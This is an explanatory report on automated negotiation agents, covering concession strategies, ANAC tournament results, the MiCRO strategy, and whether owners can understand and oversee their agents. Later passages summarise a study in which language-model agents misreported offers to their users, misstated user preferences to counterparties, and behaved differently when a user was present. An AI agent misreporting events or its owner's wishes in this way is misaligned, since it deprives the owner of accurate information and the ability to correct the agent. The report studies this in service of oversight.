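# Restricting negotiating agents to strategies their owners can understand

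## How bargaining through a software agent works

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which a computer program, called an agent, acts for at least one side. The agent exchanges offers with a human or software counterparty until both sides accept a deal or the talks fail. The agent's owner is the person or firm that sends it and bears the result. Researchers have tried automated negotiation on online trade, the load on electricity grids, parking spaces and the routing of telephone calls. It appeals to owners because it costs less, takes less of their time, avoids awkward confrontation, and searches through many more possible deals than a person would have the patience for.

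Every agent follows a strategy, a rule for deciding, based on the negotiation so far, whether to accept, walk away or make an offer, and what to offer. Some strategies can be written in one line, while others use statistical models of the counterparty and are hard even for a specialist to follow. An owner can let the agent use whichever strategy gets the best deals, or restrict it to a small set, fixed in advance, that the owner can understand, though this restriction may lead to worse deals.

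### Issues, offers and utility

A negotiation concerns one or more issues, and an offer names one value for each. *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) takes its example from British Telecom, where quoting a price for a customer's network involved several departments and some outside firms. The customer service department's agent bargained with firms that check customers' credit, and the issues were the price, the quality of the check, the completion date and the penalty for breach of contract.

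To compare offers, an agent needs its owner's preferences in numbers. The number for a deal is its utility, usually between 0 and 1. Baarslag (2014), in *What to Bid and When to Stop*, a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, gives the most common form, which adds up the issues one by one:

u(ω) = w₁·v₁(ω₁) + w₂·v₂(ω₂) + … + wₙ·vₙ(ωₙ)

Here ω is the offer, ωᵢ is the offer's value for issue i, vᵢ is the score the party gives that value, and wᵢ is the weight of the issue. The weights add up to 1. The form is easy to compute, but it ignores interactions between issues, so it cannot represent a buyer who would pay a high price only if delivery were fast.

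Each party also has a reservation value, which is the utility it would get from its best alternative if there is no deal. A rational agent neither proposes nor accepts a deal worth less than that.

From here on, this report uses a small example in which a seller and a buyer must settle the price (high, middle or low) and the delivery (slow, medium or fast). On each issue, a party's favourite value scores 1, the middle one 0.5 and the worst 0. The seller wants a high price and slow delivery, with weights of 0.6 on price and 0.4 on delivery. The buyer wants a low price and fast delivery, with weights of 0.4 on price and 0.6 on delivery. For the seller, a high price with medium delivery is therefore worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Both reservation values are zero.

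| Price | Delivery | Seller's utility | Buyer's utility | Product | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Slow | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | Yes |
| High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | Yes |
| High | Fast | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Middle | Slow | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | No |
| Middle | Medium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | No |
| Middle | Fast | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Low | Slow | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | No |
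| Low | Medium | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | No |
| Low | Fast | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | Yes |

A deal is Pareto optimal if no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Five of the nine offers are Pareto optimal. The apparent compromise in the centre of the table, a middle price with medium delivery, is not, because it gives each side 0.5, while a high price with fast delivery gives each side 0.6. The seller cares more about price and the buyer more about delivery, so both do better if each gets what it wants on its main issue than if they split the difference on both.

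Several Pareto-optimal deals usually exist, and they divide the gains very differently. The Nash bargaining solution picks the deal with the largest product of the two utilities. When reservation values are above zero, the product is usually of the gains over them. Here that deal is high price with fast delivery, with a product of 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the compromise in the centre. Researchers use the Nash solution as a benchmark of fairness, which they can do only because they see the whole table. Each agent sees only its own column and has to estimate the other.

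### Turns and deadlines

Most research uses the alternating-offers protocol. One agent makes an offer, and the other accepts it, walks away or makes a counter-offer. Counter-offers can continue until a deadline. If the deadline passes without a deal, both sides get their reservation values.

The deadline can be a number of rounds or a time limit. With a fixed number of rounds, both agents know when the last offer is due. With a time limit, an agent that computes slowly uses up time for both, and neither knows how many offers remain. Some set-ups add a discount factor, which makes a deal worth less the later it comes. Baarslag points out that without a deadline or a discount, neither side has any incentive to accept, and an agent could keep making proposals just to learn what the other side likes.

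### The classic strategies

A concession is a move to an offer that is worse for the party making it, and the simplest strategies differ only in when they concede. Faratin and colleagues described a family of time-dependent strategies, whose demands fall on a fixed schedule as the deadline nears. In the version that Baarslag uses for many experiments, the agent computes a target utility

target(t) = min + (max − min) × (1 − t^(1/e))

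where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, and max and min are the most and the least the agent will ask for. It then proposes the offer whose utility lies closest to the target, and accepts any incoming offer worth more than the target.

The number e determines when the agent concedes. If e is below 1, the agent concedes little until near the end, which the literature calls Boulware, or hard-headed. If e is exactly 1, the demand falls in a straight line. If e is above 1, the agent is a Conceder and makes most of its concessions early. With max at 1 and min at 0, a hard-headed agent with e = 0.2 still demands 0.97 halfway through the negotiation, while a linear agent demands 0.5 and a Conceder with e = 5 demands 0.13.

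The nine-offer example shows how the schedule affects the deal. If both agents are linear and exchange offers quickly, the seller starts with high price and slow delivery, then moves to high and medium, then to middle and slow, then to high and fast. The buyer starts with low price and fast delivery and concedes from there. Soon after two-fifths of the time has gone, both targets drop below 0.6 and the agents settle on the Nash solution. If the seller is hard-headed, with e = 0.2, and the buyer is still linear, the seller has barely moved when the buyer's target falls below 0.3, at about seven-tenths of the time. The buyer then accepts a high price with medium delivery, which gives the seller 0.8 and the buyer 0.3. If both are hard-headed, each gets 0.6 again, but only after about five-sixths of the time, which leaves much less room for a delay or a misjudgement. An agent that never concedes,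 sometimes called a Hardliner, takes everything from a buyer who gives way completely, but two Hardliners never agree.

Tit-for-tat strategies base an agent's offers on the counterparty's behaviour instead of on time. Faratin and colleagues defined three. Relative tit-for-tat copies the counterparty's last change in percentage terms: if a buyer raises its bid from 10 to 11, a seller asking 22 comes down to 20. A second version copies the absolute amount and adds a small random element, so that two agents imitating each other do not get stuck. The third averages the counterparty's changes over several rounds. An agent that concedes only in return is hard to exploit. The weakness, Baarslag notes, is that equal steps on an issue are not equal in utility. When the buyer in the example moves from a low to a middle price, the buyer loses 0.2 in utility and the seller gains 0.3. If the seller copies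 the step by moving from a high to a middle price, it loses 0.3 and the buyer gains only 0.2.

Faratin and colleagues also described strategies that concede more as a resource other than time runs out, such as money or the number of other firms still interested. They called each of these rules a "tactic" and let an agent blend several, with weights that could change during the talks. For example, an agent might concede little early on and more later. Such a blend is also a strategy in the sense used here, though the owner has more to keep track of.

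### Modelling the counterparty

In the linear run above, the seller moved from high price with medium delivery to middle price with slow delivery. This lowered the seller's score by 0.1. It also lowered the buyer's score by 0.1, because the buyer cares more about delivery than price. Baarslag calls such a step "unfortunate", and a seller who looks only at its own column has no way to avoid it.

In opponent modelling, the agent infers the counterparty's preferences or strategy from the offers it receives. In the example, the buyer first concedes on price while holding delivery at fast, which suggests that delivery matters more to the buyer. A seller who noticed this could skip the unfortunate step and propose a high price with fast delivery.

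An agent can use a model of its counterparty to find trades that are better for both sides. It can also estimate the counterparty's reservation value, so that it can hold out for a deal that gives the other side the least it would accept, or the counterparty's deadline, so that it can stall if it has more time. Other agents use models to judge how much they must concede to avoid a breakdown. Unless an agent has records of earlier negotiations, it must build its model from the few offers made in the current one, and when the deadline is set in real time, the computation uses up bargaining time. Modelling also makes an agent harder for its owner to follow, because its next offer depends on its current estimate of the counterparty's preferences, whereas a time-dependent agent follows a schedule the owner can draw on paper.

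### How ANAC compares strategies

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has set such strategies against each other every year since 2010. Teams submit an agent's code, and the agents negotiate with each other in a tournament over several scenarios. In the first four editions, as Baarslag describes the rules, agents had additive utilities and took turns making offers under a real-time deadline. They did not know the counterparty's preferences or strategy, and usually could not carry anything over from one negotiation to the next.

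An agent's score was its average utility across all its negotiations on both sides of each scenario, including failed negotiations but excluding those against a copy of itself. From here on, "performance" means this average. Demanding too much can lower it, and so can conceding too much. For example, an agent that gets 0.8 in half its negotiations and nothing in the rest averages 0.4, which is less than the 0.48 averaged by an agent that gets 0.6 in four out of five and nothing in the rest.

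Many negotiations failed in the first edition, which had seven teams and three scenarios. The winner, Agent K, reached no deal in 30% of its negotiations. IAMcrazyHaggler, the only entrant that made no concessions as the deadline approached, failed in 59%. Failures were common partly because the largest scenario had 188,160 possible deals, too many for most agents to handle. Every agent failed more than 60% of the time in that scenario. Agent K came first in only one scenario and won overall by doing well in all three.

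In *The current state of automated negotiation theory*, Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020) call the average by far the most common measure and note that it is meaningful only relative to a particular utility function. Tournament organisers supply that function, but a real owner has to work out the weights, and an agent can perform very well on weights that its owner got wrong.

The scoring has also changed with each year's theme. The rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) set a known number of rounds and score each deal by its advantage, which is the utility above the reservation value as a share of the most the agent could have gained. A seller with a reservation value of 0.2 who gets 0.6 has an advantage of (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. The two agents then divide one extra point according to how accurately each has modelled the other's preferences, so an agent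 gains by misleading its counterparty. An agent with no opponent model gets none of that point, however good its deals. The 2026 rankings are therefore weak evidence of how a simple strategy performs on utility alone. They do come from many negotiations, as ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* lists one tournament with 25,600 over eight scenarios.

In ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* league, which held its first full edition in 2026, agents bargain with people and can send free text along with their offers. The league named separate winners for individual advantage and for subjective evaluation. A league planned for 2027 puts a person and an agent on the same team against a third party. None of these scores measures whether an owner could follow what the agent was doing.

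### The argument for restriction

Owners have reason to care about that. Vente and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Baarslag and others, list user trust among the main obstacles to the wider use of negotiating agents, along with the difficulty of getting preferences out of people and of performing well over repeated encounters. Owners, particularly those who are not specialists, cannot tell in advance what sort of outcome the agent will bring back. Restricting the agent to strategies the owner understands is one possible remedy, and the argument for it has four premises:

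1. Simple strategies cost little. A rule such as MiCRO, which makes the smallest possible concession each time the counterparty makes a new offer, gets deals nearly as good as those of elaborate rivals.
2. Owners can understand simple strategies, in the sense that they can predict what the agent will do and recognise when it does something else.
3. Understanding improves oversight. An owner who understands the strategy is more likely to notice bad behaviour or bad terms in time, and to correct them.
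4. The improvement in oversight is worth more than the utility the owner gives up.

The following sections test each of these claims, which call for different evidence. Tournaments bear on the first, but only studies of people can settle the second and third. The fourth depends on the size of the other effects and on the stakes of the particular negotiation. If simple strategies got results as good as complex ones, even a slight gain in oversight would justify the restriction. But if owners supervise no better with a strategy they understand, the restriction doesn't justify even a small loss in results.

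All four face a tension that Vente and colleagues describe between predictability and performance, because a counterparty that can predict an agent can exploit it. They propose that an agent should be predictable only to its user. This is hard to achieve with a simple strategy. For example, a buyer who works out that the seller's demands fall in a straight line to zero can just wait for them to drop.

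## What it means for an owner to understand a strategy

The argument for restriction assumes that owners need to understand the agents that bargain for them. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues made that claim directly in *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (2017), arguing that owners will trust an agent and hand over control only if they understand its reasoning and the consequences of its actions. An agent that can do more alone is more useful, but it can also do more damage to its owner's money or reputation. They proposed showing owners the range of possible outcomes and letting them specify which means the agent may use.

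### Adoption or oversight

This claim comes from a passage on user trust and adoption, and it says that an owner's willingness to hand over control depends on understanding the agent. It does not imply that an owner who understands an agent will catch its mistakes. The paper reports no experiment testing the claim. Its closest evidence is that the automated bidders already in use, such as sniping programs on eBay and trading programs on financial exchanges, mostly follow simple rules fixed in advance. That fits the claim, but it would also be true if those markets required only simple rules.

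A feeling of understanding may be enough for an owner to adopt an agent, but overseeing it well enough to catch a bad offer takes actual understanding. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured both by asking 32 undergraduates to predict the outputs of machine-learning classifiers before and after seeing explanations, and to rate the explanations. The ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped participants predict the outputs. An owner who feels at ease may also check less. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point to evidence that people rely too heavily on automated systems and then miss faulty outputs.

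Baarslag and colleagues come closer to discussing oversight in their closing remarks. They argue that owners should take responsibility for an agent's goals and how it pursues them, and that this implies understanding what it is doing. This is a reason for owners to understand their agents, but it is not evidence that understanding makes them better supervisors.

### Four abilities and how to test them

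Since the feeling of understanding is a poor guide, a definition should rest on what the owner can do. Legibility is how well the owner can predict what the agent will do and recognise when it departs from that. An owner who understands a strategy can:

- predict the agent's next offer;
- state the worst deal the agent could agree to;
- say how the agent would react to a different counterparty;
- pick out a transcript in which the agent broke its rule.

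Researchers who plan robots' movements use "legible" more narrowly. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) defines a plan as legible if an observer can tell which goal it serves, predictable if an observer who knows the goal can tell which plan is under way, and explicable if it matches what the observer expects. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses "legible" in the same sense. The owner of a negotiating agent usually knows its goal, so legibility as this report uses the term is closer to what Chakraborti and colleagues call predictability. They point out that a plan can be explicable and still unpredictable, because several plans may look equally reasonable. Similarly, an owner may find every offer sensible in hindsight without having foreseen any of them.

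In a next-offer test, the owner sees a negotiation up to some moment and predicts the agent's next move. For instance, when three-tenths of the time has passed, the linear seller from the nine-offer example has a target of 0.7, so it will propose a middle price with slow delivery and accept only an offer worth more than 0.7. Hase and Bansal call this kind of task forward simulation, and their rules for running it also apply here. The examples that teach the owner should differ from the test items, and the owner should have to answer every item. The researcher should also measure how well people predict after seeing the same examples without an explanation.

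Their remaining rule is to balance the cases so that nobody can score well by guessing. This matters in negotiation because a hard-headed seller with e = 0.2 repeats its opening offer for the first 63% of the time. An owner who always answered "the same again" would be right every time until then without understanding the strategy. The test should therefore include many moments when the agent changes its offer or accepts.

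A useful second figure is the gain from the description of the strategy:

gain = accuracy with the description − accuracy without it

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses the same subtraction for explanations by language models. A gain near zero can mean the description is useless, or that the agent is so regular that people could predict it without it. A negative gain means the description misled them. Legibility is the accuracy the owner ends up with, and the gain is the part the description contributed.

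Owners who must give an answer cannot show that they know when a description leaves a move open. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) instead counts only the cases that an explanation allows people to predict, but this rewards explanations that are accurate but very narrow. Hong and Roth asked for both a guess and a confidence rating, which seems the better compromise for owners.

For a worst-deal test, the owner names the worst deal the agent could agree to, and the researcher compares the answer with the code or with runs against many counterparties. An owner who considers only the offers the agent would accept can get this wrong, even for the linear seller. If the seller's target falls to zero at the deadline, the worst incoming offer it will accept is a low price with medium delivery, worth 0.2 to it. But it always proposes the offer closest to its target, so near the end it will propose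 a low price with fast delivery, worth 0. Baarslag and colleagues suggest that a guaranteed range, like the price bounds Uber gives for a ride, is enough when the stakes are modest. For higher stakes, they recommend a measure of risk such as conditional value at risk, which is the average result over a chosen share of the worst cases.

In a what-if test, which corresponds to Hase and Bansal's counterfactual simulation, the owner sees a finished negotiation and says what the agent would have done if the counterparty had behaved differently. For example, the linear seller and the linear buyer settled on a deal worth 0.6 to each. If the buyer had been hard-headed, with e = 0.2, the seller would have made the same offers at the same times, because its offers depend only on time. But the talks would have lasted longer, and the seller would have accepted a middle price with fast delivery, worth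 0.3, after about seven-tenths of the time had passed. A tit-for-tat seller would have made different offers.

In a broken-rule test, the owner reads a mix of transcripts and flags those in which the agent departed from its strategy. In some, the agent kept to the strategy, and in others someone has altered a move. With three-tenths of the time gone, for example, the linear seller might offer a high price with fast delivery, which is worth 0.6 to it, when its schedule still calls for 0.7. The score has to subtract false alarms, because otherwise an owner who flagged every transcript would get a perfect score.

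*Recognising and Explaining Bidding Strategies in Negotiation Support Systems* (Koeman, Hindriks and colleagues, 2019) describes software that flags bids outside the range expected of a given strategy. In an experiment, 84 people negotiated against programs that each used one of four common strategies, and tried to name the strategy. Participants got 44% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing, although they had received training and could see both sides' preferences. Those who also received explanations identified about 15% more. Telling people which strategies would fit a move worked better than telling them that the move didn't fit their current guess. An owner has an easier job than these participants, who were studying a counterparty, because the owner knows which rule the agent should be following. Still, the result suggests that even textbook strategies are hard to recognise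 from offers alone.

All these scores depend on both the strategy and the person. Hase and Bansal's undergraduates had all taken a course in computer science or statistics, and a shop owner might do worse with the same material. Replacing people with language models would be cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns in its subtitle that such simulators can bypass the explanation. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations helped a stronger language model about half as much as a weaker one, because the stronger model already predicted well without them.

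### What legibility is not

An owner can have an agent's full source code and still be unable to predict what it will do. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposed that a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can work through every step of its calculation in reasonable time. By that standard, no type of model is inherently transparent, and a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Lipton also distinguished the size of a model from the work needed to apply it to a single case. If an agent has hundreds of rules but only three apply to any one offer, its owner might be able to check a single move but not foresee the whole negotiation. But an owner who has watched an agent bargain many times may predict it well without seeing its code.

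An explanation of moves an agent has already made adds to legibility only if it helps the owner predict the next ones. It can do that without being faithful, that is, without matching the process that produced the behaviour. Hong and Roth showed people a language model's answer to a yes/no question and asked them to predict its answer to an altered question. People predicted better after reading the model's own explanation, although earlier research gives reason to doubt that such explanations describe how the model reached its answer.

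An agent that misreports events is more dangerous to its owner than one that misreports its reasons, because the owner may have no other source for what happened. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran negotiations between language-model agents in which a simulated user could talk to its own agent but not see the exchange with the counterparty. In about 13% of runs with a user, the agent misreported the talks to the user, for example by giving the counterparty's offer as $52 when it was $48. The rate ranged from 1.3% for one model to 46% for another. An owner who receives only the agent's reports cannot detect a broken rule and needs the transcript.

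Legibility is also different from control. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. They say that intervening requires both enough understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it. Sterz and colleagues likewise list causal power and knowledge of the situation as separate conditions, and add self-control and fitting intentions. An owner may perfectly understand an agent that closes a deal in a tenth of a second and still be unable to stop it. Legibility also does not provide all the knowledge that oversight requires. An owner who can predict that the agent will accept £900 may not know that the going rate is £1,200.

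Finally, a strategy can be clear to its owner and obscure to the counterparty. Chakraborti and colleagues treat hiding a plan as the inverse of making it predictable. Baarslag and colleagues think unpredictable moves can be a good tactic, as long as the owner gets a clear account of the consequences. For instance, if a selling agent picks at random among the four offers worth at least 0.6, its owner can't name the next offer but knows it will be one of those four. A fair test of whether the owner can predict the next offer would score the owner on identifying those four offers.

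### Restriction without understanding

Understanding an agent is different from limiting it, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a firm adds a price floor to its selling agent, or more generally a check that blocks any deal worth less than 0.5. The check prevents a deal worth 0.4 even if the owner understands nothing about the agent's strategy. This protection has limits, since a buyer who holds out for 0.7 will now leave without a deal. A menu of strategies fixed in advance also limits what an agent can do, even if the owner can't explain any of them.

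Understanding without restriction is possible too. An elaborate agent that models its counterparty could display its current estimate of the buyer's priorities and the next offer it intends to make. Its owner would do well on the next-offer test simply by reading the screen, though what-if questions would be harder. The two properties can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Owner understands the strategy | Owner does not understand it |
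|---|---|---|
| Agent restricted | One linear schedule with a known floor | Five plain strategies and an opaque chooser |
| Agent unrestricted | Elaborate agent with a good explanation | Language model told to "bargain hard" |

An experiment that compares a simple restricted agent with a complex unrestricted one changes both how easy the agent is to understand and what it is allowed to do. If owners do better with the simple agent, it may be because they understood it, or only because it could do less harm. Separating these causes takes four groups of owners, one for each combination of restricted or unrestricted agent and explanation or no explanation. The result also affects how much performance an owner must give up for safety. If most of the benefit comes from a limit on deals, an owner can impose the limit and keep the stronger strategy.

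### Hard cases

MiCRO's whole rule is to make the smallest possible concession for each new offer from the other side. In the nine-offer example, a seller using it starts at 1.0 and moves to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 as the buyer makes three new offers. If the buyer only repeats its first offer, the seller soon stops conceding too, and the talks may fail. An owner can predict every step once the buyer's move is known, but cannot predict how the negotiation will end. The strategy is still highly legible by the definition above, because the four abilities concern the agent's behaviour and not the counterparty's. But Baarslag and colleagues ask that owners understand a strategy's consequences as well as its reasoning, and knowing the rule is not enough for that. The owner would also need something like a record of results against different kinds of buyer.

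A second difficulty is that a strategy can have a simple form but leave a neural network to set its numbers. In a time-dependent strategy, the number that matters most is e, the speed of concession. If the network picks e before the talks and shows it to the owner, the owner loses little understanding of the strategy. If the network can reset e at any moment, to anything between the earlier values of 0.2 and 5, the owner knows only that the agent's demand halfway through could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.97. The owner can still state the worst deal the agent would accept, as long as the network does not also set the floor.

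*Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis, 2022) uses networks to set the lengths of the phases, the choice of tactics and the threshold, and prints some of the resulting acceptance rules. One rule requires an offer to reach a certain quantile of the offers received so far, where a quantile of 0.9 is the level that nine-tenths of them fall below. In one phase the learned quantile is between 1.20 and 1.27, but a quantile cannot exceed 1. The program presumably treats this as "at least as good as the best offer so far", but an owner could not tell that from the printed rule.

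An agent that uses an opaque selector to choose among five plain strategies is a restricted agent in the full sense, and its owner may understand each strategy. However, the selector helps determine the next move, so it is part of the strategy too. *Automated Configuration and Usage of Strategy Portfolios for Bargaining* (2022) describes a learned selector of this kind, which chooses based on both the opponent and the scenario. It beat the runner-up in a simulated ANAC tournament by 5.6%. If the selector announces its choice at the start, the owner has one plain strategy to follow.

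The agent in *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (2021) is harder to follow because it reclassifies its opponent at every step and can switch between strategies or blend them. Blending also makes the broken-rule test nearly useless to the owner, because an agent that may mix a hard-headed schedule with a fast-conceding one in any proportion can make almost any demand between the two without breaking a rule.

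The instruction "bargain hard", given to a language model, is the shortest of these descriptions and the least legible. It doesn't specify an opening offer, a rate of concession or a floor, so the owner cannot predict the next offer or state the worst deal the agent would accept. Owners may not notice this, because most people feel they know what hard bargaining is. Pan and colleagues did not test this exact instruction, but their experiments show that a model can misrepresent what its user meant. One user described a preference as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the counterparty that it was "non-negotiable". Agents presented flexible preferences as fixed in 17% of runs with a user taking part, compared with 3% when the agents had only a written description.

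With a user present, the agents also opened more aggressively on average and made smaller concessions in most of the games, though the preferences were the same. Part of the reason may be that these agents had to learn the preferences by asking, while the agents without a user were given them in the prompt. Few owners answering a what-if question would think to ask whether they themselves were in the conversation. Almost any transcript is consistent with "bargain hard", so an owner reading one afterwards could seldom say that the agent had broken its instruction.

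## How a very simple strategy fares in tournaments between agents

The argument for restriction begins with the claim that simple strategies give up little performance. The best evidence for this comes from MiCRO, short for "Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers". De Jonge introduced the strategy in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (2022) and ran it against top agents from four editions of ANAC. MiCRO does not learn or model its opponent, and it has no settings to tune, but it finished first or tied for first in every test. De Jonge concluded that the tests were too easy, and did not recommend the strategy to owners.

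### The rules

Before the talks, a MiCRO agent lists every possible offer from best to worst for its owner. During the talks it keeps two counts: m is the number of different offers it has made, and n is the number of different offers it has received. On each turn it does the following:

1. It finds the lowest offer it is willing to make. If m ≤ n, this is the next unused offer on its list, number m + 1. If m > n, it is the lowest offer the agent has already made, number m.
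2. It accepts the counterparty's latest offer if that offer is worth at least as much as this lowest one, and at least the reservation value.
3. Otherwise it makes an offer of its own. If m ≤ n, it proposes number m + 1. If m > n, or if number m + 1 is worth less than the reservation value, it repeats one of its earlier offers, picked at random.

The agent needs only a ranking of the offers, so the owner has to say which of two deals is better but not by how much. This helps with one obstacle Vente and colleagues listed, the difficulty of getting people to state their preferences.

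Like tit-for-tat, MiCRO concedes only when the counterparty does, but it ignores the size of the counterparty's concessions. De Jonge explains that the agent has no access to the counterparty's utility, so it cannot measure how much the other side gave up. For the same reason, MiCRO counts any new offer from the counterparty as a concession, even if it is worse for MiCRO than the previous one.

### A run in the nine-offer example

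When both sides use MiCRO in the nine-offer example and the seller opens, they settle at the seller's fourth offer on a high price with fast delivery, which is the Nash solution.

| Round | Seller offers | Worth to buyer | Least the buyer accepts | Buyer replies | Worth to seller | Least the seller accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High, slow | 0.0 | 1.0 | Low, fast | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | High, medium | 0.3 | 0.8 | Middle, fast | 0.3 | 0.7 |
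| 3 | Middle, slow | 0.2 | 0.7 | Low, medium | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | High, fast | 0.6 | 0.6 | Accepts | – | – |

The seller's third offer is the "unfortunate" step from the linear run, which makes both sides worse off. A MiCRO agent cannot avoid such steps, but here it takes up only one round, because the buyer responds with a new offer as usual. If the buyer opens instead, the agents reach the same deal.

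A MiCRO seller also gets 0.6 from a hard-headed buyer with e = 0.2. The seller stops after two offers and waits, and the buyer agrees to a high price with fast delivery once about four-fifths of the negotiating time has passed. A linear seller got only 0.3 from the same buyer.

Against a weak counterparty, the same caution costs the owner money. Suppose the buyer is a Conceder with e = 5. It quickly makes several new offers, the MiCRO seller answers each with a concession, and they almost immediately settle on a deal worth 0.6 to the seller. A hard-headed seller with e = 0.2 would have waited, and after about three-fifths of the time the buyer would have offered a high price with slow delivery, worth 1.0 to the seller. De Jonge (2022) acknowledges in *MiCRO Agent 2022* that, although other agents can hardly exploit MiCRO, it cannot exploit weaker agents and so may score poorly in a tournament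 with many of them.

### Results against top agents

De Jonge ran four small tournaments in which every agent negotiated with every other agent, and with a copy of itself, in each domain. A domain is a set of issues and both sides' preferences. Each negotiation had a 180-second deadline. Each pair of agents negotiated at least three times per domain, and more if the averages were still uncertain by 0.01 or more. The scores below leave out negotiations between copies of the same agent, as ANAC's scores do.

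| Rivals | Domains | MiCRO's average | Best rival's average | Pairs in empirical equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top four of 2012 | 9 | 0.663 | AgentLG, 0.66 | Two MiCROs |
| Top three of 2013 | 18 | 0.66 | MetaAgent, 0.64 | Two MiCROs |
| Top three of 2018 | 18 | 0.641 | Beta One, 0.636 | Two MiCROs, or two Beta Ones |
| Top three of 2019 | 12 | 0.75 | AgentGG, 0.75 | Two MiCROs |

MiCRO's leads are small, and de Jonge treats the results against the 2012 and 2019 agents as shared first places. If negotiations between copies of the same agent count, MiCRO beats the 2012 agents outright, with 0.689 against 0.66 for AgentLG. This is because two MiCRO agents averaged 0.790 each when negotiating with each other in those domains, while no other agent got more than 0.69 against its own copy.

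The tests with newer agents were less fair to MiCRO's rivals. The 2018 agents were designed for three-party negotiations, and the 2019 agents for negotiations in which they knew only some of their own preferences. De Jonge tested both groups in two-party negotiations with full preferences. One 2019 agent, KakeSoba, also crashed in every domain with more than 1,000 offers, which left only the 12 smallest domains. The 2012 and 2013 agents were tested in the kind of negotiation they were designed for, and against them MiCRO's lead over the runner-up ranged from 0 to 0.02.

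De Jonge's detailed scores show what an owner gives up by using MiCRO against a particular counterparty, which the overall averages do not. Against seven of the 13 rivals, no agent in the tournament did better than MiCRO. Against the other six, at least one agent did, and the largest gap was 0.06, against KakeSoba, where AgentGG averaged 0.54 and MiCRO averaged 0.48. In these domains, then, an owner using MiCRO gave up at most 0.06 compared with the best agent tested. To avoid that loss, the owner would have had to know who the counterparty was and choose the right agent for it.

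These scores apply to MiCRO, not to simple strategies in general. De Jonge also ran MiCRO against the two hard-headed strategies that come with Genius, the software platform used for the tests, and it beat both. An owner who prefers a hard-headed schedule because it is easy to draw on paper cannot assume it will do as well as MiCRO.

A tournament average gives weak and strong opponents the same weight, although few owners would keep sending out an agent known to be weak. De Jonge therefore also treated the scores as a game in which each of two owners picks one agent. A pair of agents is an empirical equilibrium if neither owner could gain by being the only one to switch to another tested agent. Two MiCROs formed an equilibrium in all four tournaments. In the 2018 test, two Beta Ones also formed an equilibrium, but they scored 0.708 each, compared with 0.745 each for two MiCROs.

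One reason for this stability is that most successful ANAC agents adapt. They assume that the counterparty follows a fixed schedule, predict how far it will concede, and hold out for that. This works very well against a counterparty that does follow a fixed schedule. But an adaptive agent gives way to a counterparty that holds firm, so if everyone else adapts, an agent that holds firm does best. A MiCRO agent makes no further concessions to a counterparty that has stopped making new offers, which removes the reward for holding firm.

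A MiCRO agent can work through a large domain in small steps because it spends no time updating a model. In the largest domain, with 390,625 possible offers, two MiCRO agents always reached a deal within 80 seconds, but only because both were fast. A counterparty that took a full second over each offer would make at most 180 offers before the deadline, so a MiCRO agent would get only about 180 places down its list.

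### Why it works in these domains

De Jonge explains the results with what the paper calls balance values. Suppose both agents use MiCRO. At first each is willing to accept only its top offer, then either of its top two, then any of its top three, and so on, until some offer is acceptable to both. Each agent's balance value is the lowest utility it is willing to accept at that point. In the nine-offer example, the seller's top three offers and the buyer's top three have none in common, but both top fours include a high price with fast delivery, so both balance values are 0.6.

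De Jonge shows that a MiCRO agent never ends up with less than its balance value if its counterparty is consistent. A consistent agent that turns down an offer tries to get it back before settling for something worse. A seller who asks for $100, gets a bid of $75 and then drops to $50 is inconsistent, because the buyer had already offered more.

In the nine-offer example, this is enough to make MiCRO the best reply to itself. A consistent buyer cannot push a MiCRO seller below 0.6. Because a high price with fast delivery is Pareto optimal, every deal that gives the buyer more than 0.6 gives the seller less than 0.6. So the buyer cannot get more than 0.6, and it gets 0.6 by using MiCRO too.

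De Jonge published a general theorem in 2024. As Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, summarise it, MiCRO is optimal among all consistent strategies under conditions that typically hold in ANAC. The reasoning in the example depends on several such conditions:

- the counterparty is consistent;
- the balance values are those of a Pareto-optimal deal;
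- both balance values are above the reservation values;
- the agents have time to reach the deal, and delay costs them nothing.

A counterparty could break the consistency condition on purpose, by proposing deals it does not want in order to draw out concessions.

The theorem does not guarantee that the deal is fair or good for a particular owner. That depends on the balance values, which usually lie close to the Nash solution in the ANAC domains. De Jonge measured the distance between them in 35 domains from 2012 and 2013, with reservation values set to zero, using the larger of the two parties' differences. The distance was at most 0.1 in 29 domains and at most 0.05 in 20.

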